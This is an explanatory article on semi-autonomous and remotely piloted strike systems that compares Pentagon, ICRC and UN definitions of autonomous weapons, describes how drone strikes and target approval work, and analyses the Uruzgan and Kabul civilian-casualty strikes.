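# Semi-autonomous and remotely operated strike systems: decision support and human oversight

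## What are semi-autonomous and remotely operated strike systems?

Semi-autonomous and remotely operated strike systems are weapons that people fly or aim from a distance, or that carry out part of an attack by themselves after a person has chosen the target. They include remotely piloted aircraft, whose crews fly them and release their weapons over a data link. They also include missiles that steer themselves towards a target, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive on a target once an operator or the weapon's own software has selected it. Armed forces use these weapons alongside decision support systems, which are software that processes data and presents detections, rankings or options to a person who decides.

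Some of the technology is decades old. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 legal and policy analysis in Just Security. Newer drones carry cameras and image-recognition software, which let some of them keep working when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. As machines take over more of an attack, governments and lawyers disagree about whether a person still makes the engagement decision, meaning the decision to apply force to a particular target at a particular time.

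### Distance, functions and target selection

Strike systems can vary independently in where the operator sits, which functions the machine performs, and who selects the target. Public discussion of "drones" and "killer robots" tends to conflate the three.

A weapon's distance from its operators determines very little about how autonomous it is. A crew on another continent may control every step of a strike through a video feed, while sailors on a warship may stand a few metres from a defensive gun that selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on the subject and has a category for weapons like this gun, which defend vehicles and vessels with people aboard.

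A machine can navigate, detect objects, track them, draw an operator's attention to them, rank them, time the shot, or steer the weapon in the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). Under the directive, a weapon may do nearly all of this and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. The sophistication of a weapon's software is therefore a poor guide to whether the weapon is autonomous. A drone with modern image recognition may leave the choice of target to its operator, while the Harpy, with early-1990s electronics, was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security.

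That leaves target selection, which the directive defines as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement." Every widely used definition depends on target selection in some way, although they set the boundary in different places.

### Three definitions

The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which can attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to" engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Aurel Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, notes that the Pentagon's directive defines an operator as a person, so it reserves this choice for a human.

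The directive's glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, is not specific enough. If an operator tells a weapon to destroy any tank of that model, rather than six tanks the operator has chosen, the weapon selects the targets.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a shorter definition. Outlook India reports that the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses its targets and uses force against them without human involvement after activation. According to the ICRC, sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares them with a target profile that people defined beforehand. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* explains, in its account of the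 ICRC's position, that the person who launches such a weapon may know the type of target but not whom the weapon will hit or when.

The newest definition is in a final report that government experts adopted by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The report includes what diplomats call a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, the characterization describes one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is non-binding. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, with no mandate to negotiate a binding one.

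The experts argued for a long time over the word "identify". A draft from 2025 had only "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks. Adding "identify" can narrow the class, because a weapon must then perform all three functions to count. A government could argue that its weapon falls outside the class because a person had already identified the type of target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that when the chair restored the word, he added a paragraph to address that concern. Under the resulting draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a system stays within the characterization even if a human operator sets the target's parameters.

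The American and UN wordings differ most clearly on intention. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to engage. The chair of the UN group said that its characterization depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. His remarks appear in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, which is not an official record. A drone whose software could choose its own targets, but which its makers and users intend to fire only on an operator's order, could be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and still fall within the UN group's characterization.

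The two definitions treat groups of targets similarly. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the definition still covers the system. The ICRC's definition, as reported, has no separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, so it is less helpful for classifying weapons near the boundary.

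Despite the word "lethal" in the UN term, the December 2025 draft's characterization included weapons that could be used only to damage objects or injure people. The American directive likewise applies to both lethal and non-lethal force.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers and journalists often classify these weapons instead by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision. Just Security roughly equates the first arrangement with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

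These are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India stresses, and the directive's glossary doesn't define any of them. One reason is that they describe how people operate a weapon at a given time, and a change of orders or settings can move the same weapon from one class to another. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", because the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop.

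The phrases can also be interpreted broadly. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text describes human-in-the-loop systems as those "in which a human initiates actions", and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Requiring a human to initiate actions is looser than requiring a human to approve each attack, because a person who sends a drone to search an area has also initiated an action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that does not specify which decisions are critical.

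A person's place in the loop also doesn't show how much time they had, what they could see, or whether they could realistically have refused. Campaigners and many governments therefore use the term "meaningful human control", a contested standard under which a person must understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it. The Pentagon uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed definition either.

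### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to actual kinds of weapon. The directive explicitly names laser-guided munitions, fire-and-forget missiles and terminal guidance. The other classifications are inferences from its wording.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Under the US directive | Under the ICRC and UN wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone with a laser-guided missile | The crew, on video | Missile excluded as manually guided | Not autonomous |
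| Missile that homes on a target chosen before launch | The operator, before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous if it can attack only the chosen target |
| Loitering munition with a video link | The operator, during the flight | Semi-autonomous if it steers its own dive | Not autonomous if it cannot choose for itself |
| Drone that keeps tracking after its link fails | The operator, if the choice came before the failure | Semi-autonomous on the same condition | Unclear if it can switch to another target |
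| Drone sent to an area to find a target | The machine | Autonomous | Autonomous |

A drone crew using a laser-guided missile finds the target on a screen, decides to attack, and keeps a laser spot on the target while the missile steers towards the reflected light. The aircraft is remotely operated, but a person makes each choice. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser guidance as an example, so under the directive this missile is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous.

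A "fire and forget" missile homes in on a target chosen before launch without further human help. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classes such missiles as semi-autonomous weapons because they use autonomous functions against targets that humans have identified. This classification is straightforward when the seeker locks on before launch. Some missiles lock on only after launch, however, when several objects may be in the seeker's view. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets will be there. The classification therefore depends partly on how carefully people use the weapon, and the same missile fired towards a crowded road would be much harder to classify.

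A loitering munition with a video link circles and sends back pictures until the operator picks a target and orders the dive. Operators flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 largely by hand and gave up control only in the final dive, when terminal guidance could pursue the selected target even without a connection. A human is therefore in the loop up to the dive, but whether the operator can still call off the attack in the last seconds depends on the link and the design.

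The drone that keeps tracking after its link fails differs only slightly from the loitering munition. If the operator marked a target while the link was working, the drone is carrying out a human choice, though the operator can no longer change it. The directive treats terminal guidance onto a selected target as semi-autonomous. The classification becomes doubtful if the drone loses sight of its target and picks up something similar, or if the link fails before the operator has chosen anything. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but according to Just Security the drones could also identify and prioritise targets with their own computer vision, so how much of the selection was human depends on how narrow each group was.

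A drone sent to an area to find a target is autonomous under all three definitions. The operator chooses the place and perhaps the type of object, and the machine chooses the object. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as a weapon of this kind. Battlefield evidence is rarely conclusive, though. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council raised the possibility that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that the weapon was autonomous.

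A strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is hard to assign to either of the last two rows of the table. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Outlook India, reported that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then appeared to choose a specific target, believed to be the propane tanks. The finding is based on Ukrainian officers, outside specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If the operators had selected the station as their target, the software only chose where to hit it, which looks like terminal guidance. If they had sent the drone to find a target at the station, it was an autonomous weapon. Investigators can learn from the wreckage what the software was able to do, but little about what the operators had decided.

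A similar difficulty arises when time passes between approval and attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The formation was a specific target group when the commander approved the attack, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it. The UN chair's explanation does not resolve this, because it covers who determined the group but not how long that determination remains valid. The Pentagon may clarify the point, since a presidential memorandum in mid-2026 ordered it to update the directive within 90 days.

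### Why targeting software is not a weapon

All three definitions require a system to both select a target and attack it. Decision support software may scan drone footage for vehicles or recommend a person or building for attack (a target nomination), but it does not carry out the attack. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so its testing rules and senior reviews for autonomous weapons do not apply to a program that only recommends targets. The ICRC also accepts that using AI for navigation or intelligence analysis does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

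This line is defensible because armies have long used maps, radar and analysts' reports to find targets, and a rule that treated every such aid as a weapon would be unworkable. Ukraine's defence ministry has announced AI tools that predict enemy drone attacks and help plan artillery operations, which are very different from a machine that fires by itself.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is weak because it depends on a person properly checking the software's recommendation before the strike. Suppose that software nominates a building, an officer approves it after a glance, and a guided bomb destroys it. Under these definitions, the officer selected the target and the bomb is at most semi-autonomous, even though the software did most of the selecting in the ordinary sense of the word. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists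 call automation bias, and none of the definitions includes a measure of it.

Removing the officer could change the classification. The December 2025 draft of the UN text described a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", which is broad enough to cover targeting software connected directly to a weapon. Just Security expects autonomy to shift from single weapons to networks of connected platforms. It is also unsure which of the Pentagon's categories would cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

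### The attacker's duties

The law of war imposes the same three duties on attackers whatever class of weapon they use and whether or not software proposed the target. Distinction requires them to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for example by checking that the target is what they think it is, choosing a less destructive weapon, or calling off the attack when the facts change.

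People can carry out these duties only if they know about the particular target and its surroundings. An operator who activates a weapon that selects its own target may lack this knowledge. They may have relied on a general target profile, without knowing which vehicle the weapon would strike or who would be nearby when it did. The ICRC gives the example of a fighter who throws down his weapon and surrenders. The law protects him from that moment, but recognising his surrender may require interpreting a gesture in context within seconds.

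## How is a remotely piloted strike carried out, and who decides at each step?

The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft gets most of its information about a target through a camera and a data link. Armed forces use these aircraft for two different kinds of attack. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American crews used large drones to watch people and vehicles for hours or days, and sometimes then struck them. In Ukraine, both armies attack with large numbers of small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. The pilot steers by live video, often until impact.

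### Drones' share of casualties in Ukraine

By Ukraine's own figures, drones caused about 70% of Russian casualties in September 2026, or 32,739 of 46,230 (The Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) counts 302,000 soldiers killed or wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October. General Staff totals reported in UA.News' *New Record* (2026) imply about 381,000 Russian losses of all kinds from January to October, so drones would account for nearly 80% over the longer period.

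Outside estimates are similar. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau (2026), an intelligence service, puts the share at 70 to 80% on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. The French Institute of International Relations found that the share rose from under 10% in 2022 to 80% in 2025, according to Focus' *Потери от дронов выросли с 10% до 80%*.

Ukraine is a party to the war, and its units have a reason to claim hits because each hit earns them points they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. The ministry says that units record every hit on video and that Brave1, a state-backed defence technology organisation, verifies it. Video is better evidence than a unit's word, although it can't always show whether a soldier who fell was wounded, killed or unhurt. The outside estimates may also rely partly on Ukrainian data.

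Two other figures measure something else. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones account for over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That is a share of attacks, many of which hit equipment or hurt nobody. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claimed nearly a third of Russian losses in November 2026, but they are only one branch of the forces that fly drones.

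In Ukraine a pilot and a few colleagues can find a target, decide to attack it and fly the drone into it within minutes. A strike by a large drone usually involves many more people.

### The crew, the analysts and the commander

The US Air Force's MQ-1 Predator, now retired, needed a pilot and a sensor operator. The pilot flew the aircraft with a joystick, talked by radio to the troops below and released the weapons. The sensor operator pointed the cameras and held the laser on the target. Harper's Magazine (2017) lists two more people in the control room during the 2010 Uruzgan strike: a mission intelligence coordinator and a safety observer, who was an additional pilot. The coordinator passed on reports from the image analysts, whom crews call screeners. The analysts watched the same video from an airbase in Florida.

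Someone other than these people normally decides whether a strike will take place. When a drone supports soldiers on the ground, their commander usually holds release authority, the power to approve the use of a weapon. The commander speaks to the drone's crew through a joint terminal attack controller, a specially trained member of the ground force who directs air support. In other operations, a senior officer in a distant headquarters, often called a strike cell, holds this authority.

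A military lawyer may advise the commander on whether an attack would be lawful, but the commander decides. Crews encounter the law mainly through the rules of engagement, a command's orders on when and against whom its forces may use force. These rules draw on the law of war and on political and military aims, and they may be stricter than the law. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a study of the Uruzgan strike for the campaign group Article 36, Holder (2021) found no reference to the law of war in a transcript covering five hours of the operation, though the crew and the controller discussed the rules of engagement.

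### From the first sighting to the release order

A strike may begin with a target that staff prepared in advance, or with something that troops or aircraft come across during an operation. In the second case, the crew keeps the camera on the person or vehicle while the screeners examine the video. The pilot tells the controller how many people there are, whether they are armed, whether women or children are among them, and where they are going. The commander combines these reports with other intelligence, such as intercepted radio messages.

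The commander then needs grounds to attack. For a planned target, the grounds may be that the target belongs to an enemy force. Troops who believe they are in danger can rely on self-defence, which usually involves less review. The American rules in Afghanistan allowed force against "hostile intent", defined as the threat of imminent force against US forces or others under their protection. Under these rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", which gave commanders considerable discretion.

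The next step is positive identification, which the same rules defined as "reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". This judgement concerns the target as a whole, so seeing a rifle may support it but isn't enough alone, since a civilian may carry one too. The commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians and check where friendly troops are.

If the commander approves, the controller gives the crew the target's location and description and the position of friendly forces, and the crew repeats the key details back. The controller then clears the crew to fire. The pilot can still refuse if the scene on the screen no longer matches the description, and otherwise releases the weapon. With a laser-guided missile, the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target until impact.

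Mistakes about identity can pass through all of these steps, putting friendly troops as well as civilians at risk. On 5 April 2011, a Predator crew in Nevada was supporting about two dozen Marines whom the Taliban had ambushed. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes how the pilot powered up two missiles while the sensor operator searched for enemy fighters. The strike killed American troops.

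### What a delay of one or two seconds means

A crew on another continent sees the target with a slight delay. Large drones usually communicate through satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite and back down. The video and the crew's command each make this trip, so distance alone delays the crew's response by about half a second. Compressing the video, encrypting it and relaying it between ground stations bring the total delay to roughly one or two seconds.

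During a link delay of one to two seconds, a vehicle moving at 54 kilometres an hour travels 15 to 30 metres. If the sensor operator takes another second to react, the vehicle will be 30 to 45 metres beyond where the operator saw it by the time the command takes effect. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second moves only 1.5 to 3 metres during the link delay, but that may be enough to step out of a doorway.

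The delay does not usually make a missile miss by this distance, because once the sensor operator has marked the vehicle, tracking software on the aircraft can keep the camera and laser on it without waiting for commands from the ground. The delay matters more when something changes and a person has to intervene.

The missile's flight time is a larger problem. A missile that averages 300 metres a second needs 25 seconds to cover 7.5 kilometres, and in that time the vehicle travels 375 metres and may pass from an empty road into a village. A commander who judges the danger to bystanders from the picture at launch may therefore be assessing the wrong place.

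### Calling off a weapon in flight

The table shows what an operator can usually do after launch. Individual models differ, and several kinds of weapon exist both with and without a data link.

| Weapon | What the operator can do after launch | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided missile | Move the laser spot to empty ground | The last several seconds, while the missile can still turn far enough |
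| Fire-and-forget missile | Usually nothing | The moment of launch |
| Satellite-guided bomb | Usually nothing; some newer types accept new coordinates | The moment of release, or late in the fall if the bomb has a data link |
| Cruise missile with a satellite link | Send it to another target | Before its final approach |
| Loitering munition with a video link | Break off and resume circling, or steer away | The final dive, or part of the way into it on some models |
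| Small video-guided drone | Steer away | Almost until impact, if the link holds |

The pilot of a small drone can in principle call off a strike later than operators of other remotely piloted systems can. But the video feed often breaks up as the drone descends behind trees or buildings, and jamming can cut it off earlier. The pilot may then be unable to stop the attack just when the drone is close enough to show who the target is.

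The crew guiding a laser-guided missile must notice a problem early enough to steer the missile away. Suppose, for illustration, that the missile needs five seconds to turn clear of the people at the target, the crew needs two seconds to recognise the danger and decide, and the link adds two more. The danger must then be visible at least nine seconds before impact. A car moving at 15 metres a second covers 135 metres in that time, so a child standing that far down the road may not yet be in the part of the picture the crew is watching. The crew also needs a safe place to send the missile, and there may not be one in a crowded street.

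### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A Predator crew in Nevada had watched the vehicles for most of the previous four hours. No software chose the target. The strike is unusually well documented because the US military released much of its investigation and the *Los Angeles Times* obtained the transcript of the crew's conversations through a freedom of information request. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains that transcript.

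American special forces had landed near the village of Khod at about 3 a.m. to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio messages calling fighters to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130, a large armed aircraft, found three vehicles driving towards the village. Nothing connected the vehicles to the messages except that they were in the area. Even so, at 4:55 a.m. the ground controller told the crew that the vehicles were "bad" and said "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage".

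The gunship's crew couldn't confirm that the people in the vehicles were hostile. The controller first planned to have the gunship fire between the vehicles and the soldiers to block the road. The gunship's crew suggested that the Predator take a look first, and the controller asked the Predator crew to find out whether the passengers had weapons. At 5:31 the gunship's commander warned that he was running out of fuel, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of an essay that reconstructs the strike. The gunship soon left, and the Predator became the only aircraft watching the convoy.

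The drone's crew assumed the weapons existed. When the sensor operator noticed a cold patch on a man's chest in the infrared picture, the pilot said such men wrapped weapons in their clothes to hide them. The crew later reported three rifles, and the Florida screeners agreed. The crew described a scuffle beside a vehicle as a possible use of human shields, and when the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took this as proof that they were the enemy force.

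The screeners raised the only recorded challenge to this picture. At 5:37 the mission intelligence coordinator told the crew that a screener had seen at least one child. The sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not a rifle. Two hours later the pilot told the ground controller that the screeners had counted 21 "military-aged males", no women and two "possible children". The screener had not said "possible" in the first call, and the crew had no authority to add the word.

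The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested they were about twelve, the pilot reported "potential adolescents", and the screener agreed. The controller replied that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous". Nobody had seen anything new, but in about two minutes they had agreed on a description that no longer ruled out a strike.

By then the vehicles were driving away from the soldiers, which the Americans interpreted as an attempt to outflank them. When two Kiowa helicopters attacked at 8:46, the convoy was 21 kilometres from Khod and had been heading west for almost three hours. Even at a steady 15 metres a second in a straight line, the vehicles would have needed 23 minutes to return to the village. The ground commander authorised the strike, and its timing seems to have surprised the Predator crew.

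The survivors surrendered. Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. There were no weapons. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety. Village elders identified 23 dead, while the American investigators counted 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

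Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found failures at several levels. The Predator crew had reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were going. Headquarters staff had failed to analyse the situation or give him evidence that the vehicles were no threat. McHale also criticised the crew's habit of applying "positive identification" to weapons rather than to the target as a whole. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and ordered changes in training.

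McHale nevertheless found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's 2009 directive on reducing civilian harm. Holder regards this as the more important finding. In his view, the crew and the controller settled on a strike early and then looked for weapons, adult men and threatening movements that would make it permissible. He does not think they knowingly disguised civilians as fighters. Nobody in the transcript suggests that the passengers might not be Taliban.

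The two explanations lead to different remedies. If inaccurate reporting was the main cause, better training and clearer terminology should help, and McChrystal ordered both. If Holder is right, a well-trained crew could repeat the mistake, because its task was to find evidence for an attack rather than to find out who was in the vehicles. The controller's words at 4:55 support Holder, since he spoke before the Predator arrived. McHale's findings support the other explanation to some extent, because the screeners saw children and he concluded that passing their assessments to the controller could have prevented the strike.

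The investigation papers on the Uruzgan strike show that safety from enemy fire wasn't enough to ensure calm judgment. The crew in Nevada was in no danger, but it believed that the soldiers on the ground were, and it shared their view of the convoy. Supporters of remote warfare often claim that drone crews can judge more calmly than soldiers in a fight because they are safe. Drone Wars UK's *Drones and the ‘propensity to kinetic action’* (2012) goes further than the finding above and argues that the papers refute this claim.

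### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier an Islamic State suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghan civilians, and US forces expected another attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a strike cell in Qatar followed a car for eight hours and made a series of assumptions about it. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that the operators believed the car contained Islamic State fighters and explosives.

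The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him, three of his children, a cousin and other young relatives, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021), which lists victims as young as two.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. He was outside the chain of command that had planned it, and he interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he concluded the strike resulted from "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. People who thought they were following a bomber took ordinary errands as evidence that they were right.

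Said found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The Pentagon published a short summary and classified the full report, so there is no public transcript like the one from Uruzgan. The summary doesn't show whether anyone in the strike cell argued against firing.

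Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said's team found evidence of a child in surveillance video from two minutes before the strike. That is far longer than a two-second link delay, and was long enough to hold fire if someone had noticed. According to the Washington Times (2021), Said thought the analysts could easily have missed the child. He also pointed out that his investigators had weeks to study the material, while the strike cell had hours.

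That is a fair defence of the individuals but a weaker one of the method. In both Uruzgan and Kabul, the people involved watched for hours without correcting their first assumption. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for evidence against that assumption.

Said repeatedly warned reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that his own account casts doubt on the methods behind the whole programme. American forces had made a very similar mistake in Uruzgan eleven years earlier, which gives that criticism some support. But both strikes became famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen. Holder has urged governments to publish transcripts and video from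 strikes that seemed to go well, so that researchers could compare them.

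## How does raw intelligence become an approved target?

The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul formed their view of the target while watching it for a few hours. Analysts may describe a building or base years before anyone attacks it, and the commander who approves the attack usually works from their file. Armed forces therefore put the file through a series of checks. The American process is the best documented, and US allies use similar steps under other names.

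### From collection to a target file

Satellite and drone images show where a building stands, how it is laid out and whether it has changed. They reveal its purpose only through indirect signs such as guard posts, antennas or parked vehicles. Intercepted signals can locate a phone or a radio and sometimes reveal what people say over it, but they don't prove who was holding it. Human sources can explain what happens inside a building, though they may be mistaken, out of date or lying to settle a grudge. Analysts combine the three so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

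Target development turns this material into a proposal. Specialised analysts record what the object is, what it does for the enemy, how its loss would help the commander's plan, and the coordinates of the points to hit. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the American database of potential targets and gives each one a "basic encyclopedia" entry, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains. An entry can remain in the database for many years after the analyst who wrote it has left the post.

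### The checks before approval

The table shows who is normally responsible for each step and which parts of the step remain when the target may be gone within minutes.

| Step | Who answers for it | If the target is fleeting |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Target analysts | The crew and the strike cell describe the target by radio or text |
| Vetting of the intelligence | Intelligence analysts, preferably from outside the team that built the file | Whoever is watching the video |
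| Legal and policy validation | The commander's targeting staff, advised by a military lawyer | The commander applies the rules of engagement, with a lawyer on call if there is one |
| No-strike list | Intelligence staff maintain it and planners check it | A quick search of the area, if the list is to hand |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained analysts on the commander's staff | A rapid estimate, or a look at the surroundings on video |
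| Choice of weapon | Weapons specialists | Whatever is already within reach |
| Approval | The commander with authority, or the defence secretary or president for some sensitive targets | The commander on duty or on the ground |
| Assessment afterwards | The command's analysts, then the DIA | The crew's video first, with fuller analysis only if someone orders it |

Vetting checks whether the object is what the analysts took it to be and where they placed it, and how old the evidence is. Validation determines whether attacking such an object would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval headquarters can correctly advise that a naval headquarters is a lawful target without verifying that the building is one.

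The no-strike list contains places that the law protects, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. It works only for places that someone has identified as protected and added to the list. If the target database lists a school as a barracks, planners are unlikely to find it on the no-strike list.

The collateral damage estimate begins with positive identification. An analyst then draws a circle around the aim point, sized to the weapon's effects, and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are any, planners try a smaller weapon, a different fuse or angle, or another time of day. If civilians would still be at risk, the analyst estimates how many, using standard figures for how many people occupy each type of building by day and by night. In simplified form:

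expected civilian casualties = floor area affected × civilians per square metre × share of them likely to be killed or injured

In an invented example, an 800-square-metre building holds one civilian for every four square metres during school hours, and a blast would kill or injure half of them. The casualty estimate is 800 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 100 people. If the file describes the same building as a military store, the assumed civilian density is zero, and so is the estimate. A high estimate sends the decision to a more senior commander, but an estimate of zero prompts no extra scrutiny.

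A long series of checks gives much less protection than it seems to if they all rely on the same description. Suppose each of four reviewers would catch a wrongly identified building nine times out of ten. If all four investigated the building independently, one such error in 10,000 would get through. If the last three accepted the first reviewer's identification, one in ten would get through.

Battle damage assessment follows the strike and has three phases, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In these phases, analysts can record a success whenever the weapon hits the building in the target file, even if the file is wrong. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery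 and other intelligence to judge what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

### Prepared and fleeting targets

Planners use "deliberate targeting" for attacks on targets prepared in advance and "dynamic targeting" for attacks on targets found during an operation. A headquarters can stay in the target database for years, but a mobile missile launcher may be in the open for only ten minutes. The people who find it have to identify it, get approval and strike before it moves.

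The duty of precaution requires only what is feasible, and ten minutes leaves time for fewer checks. Independent vetting is weakened most, because the people who found the target usually also judge whether the evidence is good enough, and nobody outside the operation has time to review it. In Uruzgan, even the Florida screeners, who came closest to being independent reviewers, relied on the crew to pass on their doubts.

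Aircrews on urgent missions may not have the no-strike list. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without a copy, General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that November. The coordinates of the real target, a building that the Taliban had reportedly seized, led the crew's sensors to an empty field. The crew then picked the hospital because it was nearby and roughly matched the description.

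Someone is normally watching a fleeting target, so the attack can still be stopped if a child walks into view. But when a ship launches a cruise missile at a building in an old file, nobody may be looking at the building unless planners have ordered a new image.

Some strikes combine the weaknesses of both kinds. A target may sit in the database for a decade, yet planners may spend only a few minutes on it when they choose it for the opening of a war.

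### How target data mislead

Old data are dangerous mainly because a building's use can change while its shape stays the same. A ten-year-old picture of a runway may still be good enough, but a rented office can change tenants in a month. An expiry date on the file helps only if someone is required to act when it passes.

A precise weapon can still hit the wrong building if the target's location is wrong. On 7 May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office and had used an unsound method to work out its position from its street address. The databases that should have revealed the mistake did not have the embassy's current location, and reviewers later in the process missed both errors.

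Mistakes about identity often arise when analysts infer who someone is from what they do, as the strike cell in Kabul did with Zemari Ahmadi's errands. Identifying someone by an intercepted phone can also lead to mistakes, because people lend and sell phones.

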